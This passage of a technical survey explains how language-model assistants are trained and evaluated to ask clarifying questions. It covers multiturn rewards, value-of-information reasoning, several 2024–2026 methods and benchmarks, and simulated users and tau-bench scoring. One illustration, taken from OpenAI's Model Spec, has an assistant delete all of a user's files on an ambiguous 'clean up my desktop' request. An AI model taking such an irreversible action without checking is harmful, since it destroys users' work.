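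If the assistant sends the driver immediately, 60% of customers need nothing more. The other 40% write back. Suppose the second reply helps only half of them because the wrong driver is now installed. The average reward is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.76. If the assistant asks first, every customer has to write a second message. Suppose 95% of them then get the right driver. The average reward is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

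| First reply | Chance that it contains the right driver | Average reward for the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Send the driver for model A | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Ask which printer | 0 | 0.85 |

A rater who sees only the first reply would prefer the driver, though the question leads to a better result. But if 90% of customers owned model A, sending its driver would earn 0.94 and asking would still earn 0.85. The two choices would earn the same if 75% of customers owned model A. So a reward for the whole conversation favours a question only when it is worth the user's time.

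### How CollabLLM looks ahead

When the assistant has just replied, nobody knows how the conversation will end. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, estimated the outcome by simulating what might come next. Lewis and colleagues' negotiation agent did something similar before every message it sent. CollabLLM does it only during training, so the finished model can reply without looking ahead. The procedure has five steps:

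1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who has a goal, such as a particular article to end up with. Its instructions tell it to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes.
3. The assistant and the simulated user continue the conversation three times after each reply, for up to two more turns.
4. Each of the three conversations gets a score, and their average is the reward for the reply.
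5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

If h is the conversation so far, m the new reply, f the turns that follow and g the user's goal, the multiturn-aware reward is the average score over possible futures:

MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R*(h, m, f | g) ].

The score R* has two parts, R* ≈ R_ext + R_int. The extrinsic part measures success at the task by comparing the final answer with a reference, such as the correct solution or the original article:

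R_ext = S(final answer, reference answer).

The intrinsic part covers length and interactivity:

R_int = −min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + R_LLM.

R_LLM is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for how engaging and interactive the assistant was. For maths, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.5. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Suppose three continuations of a maths conversation each use 1,000 tokens and score 0.6 for interactivity, and two of them reach the right answer. Their total scores are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, so the reply's reward is their average, about 0.77.

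In one example, a user asked for a Python function to split a text file into words. One reply was a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about the user's preferences. A language model judge that rated each reply for helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. Scoring the replies by looking two or three turns ahead gave the question a much higher reward.

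### What the look-ahead achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in four ways. Two versions learned from prepared conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant, one by likelihood training on the best replies and one by DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. The other two started from these versions and learned further through live practice, one with PPO and one with more DPO. The table compares all four with the original model and with the same model instructed to ask questions.

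| Model | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code pass rate (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | Interactivity on documents (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| Likelihood, prepared conversations | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| DPO, prepared conversations | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| PPO, live practice | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |
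| DPO, live practice | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, comparing the last row with the model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains are small. Maths accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. That is about eight more correct answers on 200 problems, which could be due to chance. A different version achieved the best document score, 38.5. Still, every trained version beat the prompted model on all three tasks, so some improvement is likely.

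Some of that improvement may come from imitating GPT-4o, a stronger model. An experiment on documents gives better evidence that looking ahead helps, because it changed only the reward. Rewards for the immediate reply did worse than rewards that included future turns, even when the immediate rewards combined task success, length and interactivity.

The reported 46.3% rise in interactivity is weaker evidence, because interactivity was also part of the training reward, so the rise mainly confirms that training raised the score it targeted. The judge was instructed to give the top score to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". On documents, interactivity improved by 0.46 and BLEU by only about 0.05, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two counted equally, as the formula implies, most of the increase in reward came from the judge's rating of the assistant's manner.

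A study with 201 paid online workers provides a more independent check. Each worker wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the untrained model or the prompted model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. One worker complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another said that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study can't show whether people would choose to talk for that long.

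CollabLLM also asked more unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on programming and asked it questions about short stories, some of which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when a question is ambiguous, CollabLLM does better than the untrained model only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

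### Comparing whole conversations

CollabLLM needs up to six simulated exchanges to score one reply. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from work on mathematical reasoning, instead compares whole conversations. The assistant holds several conversations about the same task, and each gets a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

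If one of four conversations succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful conversation has an advantage of 1.73, and the others each have −0.58. Training makes every token the assistant wrote in the successful conversation more likely and those it wrote in the others less likely. If all four conversations earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

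A limit keeps any one update from changing the model too much. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the assistant wrote it. The quantity to raise is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token from a successful conversation brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%.

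Like earlier policy gradient methods, GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. *MIMESIS* supplements GRPO with coaching notes on individual replies, based on the simulated user's thoughts and reactions. The agent learns from the notes in training but doesn't receive them during a conversation.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models in five simulated settings, then tested them on those and three others. The settings included booking a trip, persuading someone and guessing what the user is thinking of. In each setting, software awarded points whenever the assistant made progress. Using each turn's points as that turn's reward made training collapse. In the guessing game, for instance, a question that rules out half the possibilities earns no points, though the final guess depends on it.

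The best results came from giving every turn equal credit and scoring the whole conversation by

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where rⱼ is the number of points earned at turn j. With an illustrative γ of 0.9, a point is worth 0.81 at the third turn and 0.48 at the eighth. This puts a price on questions. If a question delays success by one turn, it has to raise the chance of success from, say, 60% to at least 67%.

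With this score, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.565 across all eight settings, compared with 0.508 when Qian and colleagues added up the points. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.470. But trips made up 471 of the 1,010 test cases, and the Qwen model had been trained to book them. Without those cases, Gemini would have averaged 0.58 and the Qwen model 0.56.

The trained model did better with real people than with a simulated user in two of the games. In the guessing game, it scored 0.78 with people and 0.56 with the simulated user. People volunteered hints, such as roughly how long ago an event took place, while the simulated user usually said only yes, no or maybe. The model could evidently use fuller answers, though people playing a game may be more patient than customers.

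### Does it beat scoring one reply at a time?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, all using GRPO and the same two language model judges. One version learned to write the next reply in recorded conversations, and the judges scored only that reply. The others trained by holding whole conversations with simulated users.

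The results depended on the simulator. On 1,024 tasks from real users, the assistant trained on single replies won 57% to 63% of comparisons with assistants that had practised with a language model prompted to play a user. It tied, at 49.3%, with one that had practised with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. In this test, each assistant wrote one reply to a fixed history, which favours the single-reply assistant and gives no credit for a useful question asked earlier. In full simulated conversations, the assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100.

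Suh and colleagues also had 283 people choose between assistants while writing. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. The study didn't include the assistant trained on single replies, so it doesn't show which kind of reward produces the assistant people prefer.

CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing model, yet people preferred it to the untrained model on nearly the same writing tasks. This may be because Wu and colleagues compared documents with a reference article and used conversations generated by GPT-4o in training, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on judges' scores alone.

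Wang and colleagues found little benefit when they tried to reproduce part of CollabLLM by applying its DPO training on prepared conversations to Gemma 3 4B. Maths accuracy stayed at 82.3%, and BLEU on documents rose only from 32.2 to 33.1. But they didn't reproduce the live practice that gave Wu and colleagues their best results, and Gemma could already solve most of the maths problems.

The computation needed to judge all these conversations is easier to reduce. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users to rate each reply from 1 to 5 before answering it. Using these ratings as the reward worked about as well as using separate judge models and took less than half the computation.

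### Predicting the user's response

An assistant that can predict a complaint can fix the problem before the user sees it. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this in a system called CToM. At each turn, the assistant chooses whether to ask a question, draft an answer or submit the last draft the user saw. If it chooses to draft, it:

1. writes a draft that the user can't see
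2. predicts how the user would reply to it
3. revises the draft if the predicted reply contains signs of dissatisfaction, such as "wrong" or "instead"
4. shows the user the latest draft once the predicted reply is favourable or it has made three revisions.

After each training conversation, a simulated user also replies to the hidden drafts. Alongside GRPO, the assistant then learns to predict all these replies through likelihood training. An angry reply can therefore affect the message that provokes it, which doesn't happen in ordinary likelihood training.

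The reward for a conversation is

R = R_task − 0.01 × C,

where C is between 0 and 1 and combines the number of user messages with the length of the messages on both sides. The penalty looks too small to matter, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If four conversations all solve a problem, their rewards differ only in C, and the division turns those tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

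| System | Maths solved (%) | Code tests passed (%) | Document similarity (ROUGE-L) | Assistant turns per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| CToM without training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 4.9 |
| CToM without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The gain over ordinary GRPO is clearest in maths. In programming, it is smaller than the standard error of about three points.

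A writing assistant trained with ordinary GRPO always stopped after the first draft, even though the training used the same reward for whole conversations. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce questions that a model never asks. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by first training their models to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. Models that skipped this step soon stopped improving.

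Training the system to make predictions reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in programming and 17% in writing, compared with the same system without that training. But Zeng and colleagues left ordinary GRPO out of this comparison because it hardly interacts with the user. With CToM, the simulated user wrote about four replies per document for a gain of 1.2 points over ordinary GRPO, and some people might prefer to edit the first draft themselves. CToM also uses time and computing power on work the user doesn't see. One reply to a maths problem can require four drafts and four predictions, up to 9,728 tokens in total, but the effort penalty counts only the draft shown to the user.

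Making CToM ask more questions lowered its scores. A bonus for varying its actions raised the share of its actions that were questions from 0% to 22% in maths and from 33% to 46% in writing, but maths accuracy fell by 7 points and the writing score by 0.3. The maths problems were already complete, so there was little to ask about. The bonus also rewarded variety regardless of timing, so the result isn't evidence against well-chosen questions.

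CToM's predictions improved. In programming, their word overlap with the simulated user's replies rose from 14 to 44 out of 100. But Qwen3-32B played the user in both training and testing, and real people may be harder to predict. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

CollabLLM, UserRL and CToM are research projects on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Companies' accounts of deployed assistants offer less direct evidence. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, which could mean rewarding the whole conversation or just the question itself. Alibaba's live pharmacy service is a closer example, but its rewards came from recorded conversations, so they didn't depend on what the assistant's own questions led to.

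## Teaching a model when a question is worth asking

Scoring whole conversations rewards a useful question only indirectly, through everything that happens afterwards. A more direct test, from decision theory, is whether the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the time it takes the user to give it. Several training methods reward part of that comparison, but most leave out the user's time.

### The value of information

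Suppose a user might have any of several intents i, with probabilities P(i), and U(a, i) measures how good action a would be for intent i. Without asking, the assistant does best to choose the action with the highest average U. After a reply r, it can update the probabilities and choose again. The value of information is the expected improvement:

VOI = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ Σᵢ P(i | r) U(a, i) − maxₐ Σᵢ P(i) U(a, i).

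The assistant should ask a question if the value of the question is greater than c, the penalty for asking it. A question has no value if the assistant would take the same action whatever the user replied.

For example, someone asks an assistant to book a table for "next Friday", which could mean this week's Friday or the one after. The assistant thinks the later date is 80% likely. A wrong booking would cost the user 20 minutes, and answering a question would cost 1 minute. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes, so the assistant should ask. In general, if the likelier of two meanings has probability p and a wrong guess costs L, asking is better when

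(1 − p)L > c, or p < 1 − c/L.

With a question that costs 1 minute, the best choice switches at these points:

| Loss from a wrong guess | Ask if the likelier meaning is less probable than |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 95% |
| 100 minutes | 99% |

The likelier of two meanings always has a probability of at least 50%, so asking never pays when a mistake costs only 2 minutes.

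These figures assume that the reply always gives the right date. If 10% of replies point to the wrong date, asking reduces the chance of a wrong booking from 20% to 10%, not to zero. The question is then worth 2 minutes instead of 4, and the switching point for a 20-minute loss falls from 95% to 85%.

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied this reasoning to spoken dialogue systems at Microsoft, building on a paper they had published the year before. One prototype acted as a receptionist. A visitor asked whether it could get a friend of his who was on the third floor. The speech recogniser garbled the request, and the system's best guess, with a probability of about one half, was that the visitor wanted directions. The system asked him to repeat himself because that had a higher expected utility than acting on the guess.

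When Paek and Horvitz's system had to troubleshoot, it used the value of information to choose what to ask, such as whether other people had come into the area. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of questions, so they looked only one question ahead. They also had to supply the probabilities and utilities, partly by hand. A language model doesn't come with these numbers, so developers try to train it to judge when a question is worth asking.

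### Imitating questions that helped

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on its own best questions. It combined everyday requests with invented users to make 25,500 pairs, 500 of them for testing. GPT-4 read a description of each user and wrote a personalised answer. Mistral didn't see the description and had to question another model that played the user.

For each training pair, Mistral held ten conversations with up to three questions each. The researchers kept the conversation s with the highest value of

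log p₀(GPT-4's answer | request, s),

where p₀ is the probability under the original Mistral. They fine-tuned Mistral on the questions from these conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. When the original model wrote the answers in both cases, those based on the trained model's questions won 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three. Much of the improvement therefore came from making better use of the replies, not just from asking better questions.

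Andukuri and colleagues had to train Mistral on its own answers as well as its questions. When trained only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Training it on GPT-4's answers didn't work because they contained facts the user had never mentioned to Mistral, and Mistral learned to make up such details.

The method teaches a model what to ask but not whether to ask. Every training conversation included a question, even though one of the requests was about which wine goes best with steak, and most people would be happy to get an immediate answer to that.

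### Rewarding answers that bring new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, rewarded each question separately. They used professional writing tasks from 25 fields and hid two parts of each task, the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document. The assistant could ask a simulated user up to five questions. Each question earned

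- r = 1 if the user's answer drew on at least one hidden sentence
- r = 0 otherwise.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, and GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation. The documents met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% when the original Qwen asked the questions. Fine-tuning Qwen on synthetic conversations instead of training it with this reward lowered the average to 46%.

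The paper also reports that people preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini by 42 percentage points (62% wins, 20% losses) and its outlines by 28 points (50% wins, 22% losses). Three annotators judged only 30 pairs of outputs, and they were told to prefer questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, which aren't always the ones most worth answering.

This reward is the same for a trivial hidden detail as for a vital one, and the model gets it twice if it asks for the same detail twice. Hiding the procedure also encourages the model to ask the user how to do the job. For a plan to teach maths to six- and seven-year-olds, the trained model asked how it could build lesson plans on existing knowledge while using varied teaching methods. The simulated user could consult an expert's procedure, but a teacher who wants help with a plan may be hoping that the assistant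 knows how to do this.

### Grading the question itself

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, set out to teach both when to ask and what to ask. They wrote 25,000 booking conversations containing ambiguities, based on MultiWOZ, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The reward was

R = R_format + R_clarify.

R_format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its question between the correct markers. R_clarify is a language model's score for the question, based on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether the question helps complete the task. The reward does not depend on the booking.

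| Training | Tasks completed (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 8.1 |
| Likelihood | 28.8 | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7 | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2 | 5.8 |

The trained model completed 20.5 percentage points more tasks than the untrained one (the abstract gives 20.14), and in fewer turns. This is good evidence that well-chosen questions can save time overall. But training with DPO on pairs of conversations with and without a clarifying question worked equally well, within the margin of error, so the gain doesn't depend on grading each question.

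The reward also does little to teach the model when not to ask a question. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that it has no explicit penalty for unnecessary questions, and a model that asked a good question at every opportunity would receive the maximum reward. The shorter conversations suggest that this didn't happen in their test, but the test goals came from the same MultiWOZ conversations as the training data, so the results may not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

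### Measuring how much the reply helped

In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the reward for a question depends on how much the reply helps to predict the correct answer. Their method, CIGAsk, has a fixed copy of the model calculate the probability of the correct answer y with and without the user's reply u:

gain = log P₀(y | conversation, question, u) − log P₀(y | conversation, question).

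In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, and the user repeats the request. The trained model asks which period the user means, and the user answers 2019. If that reply raised the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain would be log 4 = 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question would be 0.42.

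The gain isn't quite the value of information. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.004 earns the same 0.42, though the model will almost certainly still get the answer wrong. Nor does the gain include the user's time. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
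| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

With this bonus, failing to ask about an ambiguous request lowers the reward by 0.6 relative to asking, and asking an unnecessary question lowers it by 0.3. Considered alone, the bonus favors asking when the probability that a request is ambiguous exceeds one third.

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o played the user. F1 measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

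| Qwen2.5-7B | F1 | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer directly | 31.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Told to ask every time | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Free to choose | 48.1 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Likelihood training | 58.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| CIGAsk without the gain | 74.4 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 73.6 | 17.1 | 3.6 |

When the untrained model could choose whether to ask a question, it asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. The bonus contributed most to asking at the right time. This gain led to better answers after a question, but the model also asked more unnecessary questions.

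Clear requests are much more common than ambiguous ones, so asking about 26% of them produces many unnecessary questions. In 1,000 requests, the trained model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be about clear requests. The method doesn't always have this problem. Gemma 2 9B, trained the same way, asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 77.4.

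All of these results come from single training runs, and they depended heavily on some details. Changing the bonus to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered Qwen's F1 to about 70. F1 fell to 60.7 when the model being trained, rather than a fixed copy of it, calculated the gain. The method also needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training example, so it suits tasks like looking up figures better than tasks like writing a speech.

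### Counting the cost

Good final answers can hide a tiresome conversation. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench, which scores a whole conversation by

R = U − C − P.

U is 1 if the assistant identifies what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. C is proportional to the number of tokens the assistant produces. P adds penalties for unhelpful exchanges, such as questions that don't address the ambiguity or that come after the user has resolved it.

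Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the model's. The planner knows the possible meanings and which questions would distinguish them. Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the planner's advantage over answering immediately. A result of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately.

| Model | Right intent (%) | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
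|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9 | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5 | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5 | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right intent about equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and scored little better than a guesser. K2Think V2 is the most extreme case, though questions account for only part of its score. It asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1 but used 40 times as many tokens, so its extra tokens came mostly from longer output rather than more questions. If that output included reasoning the user never saw, the score exaggerates the burden on the user.

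The ranking also depends on how heavily Ta and colleagues weight costs and penalties. If these counted for a quarter as much, Scout would overtake DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

Questions helped less when users were less helpful, as in the restaurant example. With a cooperative simulated user, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.1 questions and identified the right intent 71.1% of the time. With a vague one, it asked 2.0 questions and identified the right intent 67.1% of the time. Every request in RegretBench is ambiguous, so it can't measure how often a model asks needless questions about clear requests.

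### When a guess or a draft is better

Many users would rather correct a reasonable first attempt than answer questions first. The PACIFIC results partly support this preference, since asking every time nearly halved the untrained model's score. But the prompt in that test used a fixed template for the question, and most of the requests didn't need clarification. On AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions of which 79% are ambiguous, the same approach raised the share of exactly correct answers from 5.8% to 7.6%. These results are stronger evidence against asking indiscriminately than against asking well-chosen questions.

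RegretBench, by contrast, provides some evidence that asking too little hurts performance. K2-V2 almost never asked and found the right intent 39% of the time, while every other model asked roughly one or more questions and succeeded at least 64% of the time. The models differ in other ways, but the gap is large. None of these tests measured annoyance, because simulated users don't lose patience with repeated questions. The CollabLLM study did involve people, who were more satisfied and finished sooner with the model trained to ask.

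A guess can be better than a question if it is easy to undo. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. A user tells an assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. If the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the files deleted, and the user would lose 500 minutes of work if it is wrong, deleting them has an expected loss of 50 minutes. Asking takes 1 minute of every user's time. Moving the files into a folder takes 1 minute only for the 90% of users who then have to request deletion, an average of 0.9 minutes. Moving the files is therefore slightly better than asking and far better than deleting them.

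This works only if the user can see what the assistant assumed. In the carryforward example, the untrained model answered 131,028 when the correct figure for 2019 was 73,260, and the user couldn't have known from the number alone that it was wrong. The assistant could have avoided the error without asking a question by giving labelled figures for both years. CIGAsk's training would discourage that, because F1 penalises words that aren't in the correct answer.

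The 2025 Model Spec takes a position close to the value of information. It tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The version of 29 October 2026 adds guidance on inferring intent. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new subsection "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

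Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the earlier advice on asking probably still applies. Context can make a question unnecessary. An assistant that remembers how a user talks about dates may be more than 95% sure which Friday they mean. But if that memory came from someone else using the same account, the assistant would be just as confident and might book the wrong night.

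## Simulated users and tests of task success

To test whether an assistant's questions lead to better outcomes, a developer needs a user to talk with it and a way to score the results. A language model usually plays the user, and a program usually does the scoring. Either one can make the assistant look better or worse than it would with real people.

### Scoring the outcome

Scores such as BLEU count the words a reply shares with a reference reply. If the reference is "Your train leaves at 9:15", the reply "Your train leaves at 9:45" matches four of the five words, even though a passenger who relied on it would miss the train. The reply "Departure is quarter past nine" gives the correct time but shares no words with the reference.

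MultiWOZ, the collection of booking conversations, has two scores that are closer to the task goal. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system offers a hotel, train or restaurant that fits the user's requirements. The success rate also requires the system to supply every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number. Researchers usually calculate both by inserting the system's replies into recorded conversations, so the system doesn't book anything. Zhao and colleagues' word-level model scored well even though its replies were unreadable.

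Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, checked what the agent had actually done. They work at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and uses software tools to read and change a database of orders or flights. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

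where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Whatever course the conversation takes, the agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

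This works only if each task has one correct outcome. To find ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that allowed more than one result. The score also misses some policy violations. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm still gets full marks. When the agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent may pass by doing nothing.

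*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) applies the same test to 89 booking scenarios from MultiWOZ. It leaves out requests for information, because answering them doesn't change the database.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail when the next customer words it differently. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

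pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With nine successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 36/45 = 0.80.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, it will succeed on all eight attempts at a task only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. Tests of programming often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which would be almost 100% here. That measure suits a programmer, who can test eight programs and keep one that works, but not a customer who wants to cancel something and can't choose the best of eight attempts.

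An agent that always solved the same 90% of tasks would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90% as well. GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 tests, completed 61.2% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others rarely.

### Newer versions, and faults in the old one

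In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support tasks in which the customer also has tools. If a phone has lost its connection, the agent may have to tell the customer which setting to change and rely on them to change it. The tools also limit what the simulated customer can do and observe, which keeps its answers consistent with the state of the phone. According to the paper's lay summary, the best assistants in the original tests completed 34% to 49% of the new tasks, and performance dropped by about 20% when an agent had to guide a user instead of acting alone.

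Sierra released the third version, *𝜏³-Bench*, on March 18, 2026, adding banking and voice tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents before it can act. The voice tasks add accents, background noise and interruptions. In the voice comparison, text agents that didn't reason before replying completed about 54% of the tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. They often failed because they misheard a name or an email address and couldn't confirm who was calling.

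| Tasks | Agent | One attempt (%) | Every attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2 | just under 25 (of eight) |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 9.3 (of four) |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4 | 20.6 (of four) |

The banking figures come from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, which also reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Even when Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed for the banking tasks, the best result was only about 40%, so finding the documents isn't the only difficulty. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5, so the best current score may well be higher.

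Errors in the test caused some of the older failures. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or descriptions that contradict the policy. The highest score on all 50 tasks was 58.8%, while *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent that scored 83.1% on the other 26. If one agent had both scores, it would have passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. Sierra corrected older tasks in the third version, and many of the corrections came from outside audits.

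Scores can also be too high. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results because the worked examples given to that agent included tasks from the test.

### Building a simulated user

Most developers simulate users by instructing a language model to play a user with a particular goal. The simulated users in τ-bench, in CollabLLM's training and in the experiments that split a task into shards all work this way. Suh and colleagues tried three versions. The simplest used only the instruction. In the second, a real person's message opened the conversation and the model wrote the rest. The third added a randomly chosen personality, such as someone impatient who expects quick answers.

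Imitation applies likelihood training to the user's side of the conversation. The model reads a recorded exchange, often with a summary of what the person wanted, and learns to predict the person's next message. This produces more natural wording but, as with assistants, doesn't teach the model how to get a request across, and the simulator tends to drift from its goal. UserLM-8B, which was trained this way, sometimes ended a conversation before stating all its requirements and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

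A good agent can fail a test because the simulated user left out needed information, such as the date of a flight. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* therefore uses a language model to check whether the simulated user conveyed everything essential.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, started from imitation and added reinforcement learning. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, earned

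r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

- Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts acting as the assistant. Otherwise it is 1.
- Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulator has conveyed, according to a language model judge.
- Naturalness is 1 if a detector, trained to tell real users from simulated ones, takes the messages for real. Otherwise it is 0.
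- Termination is 0.2 for ending the conversation once everything has been said, −0.2 for ending it too early, and 0 for never ending it.

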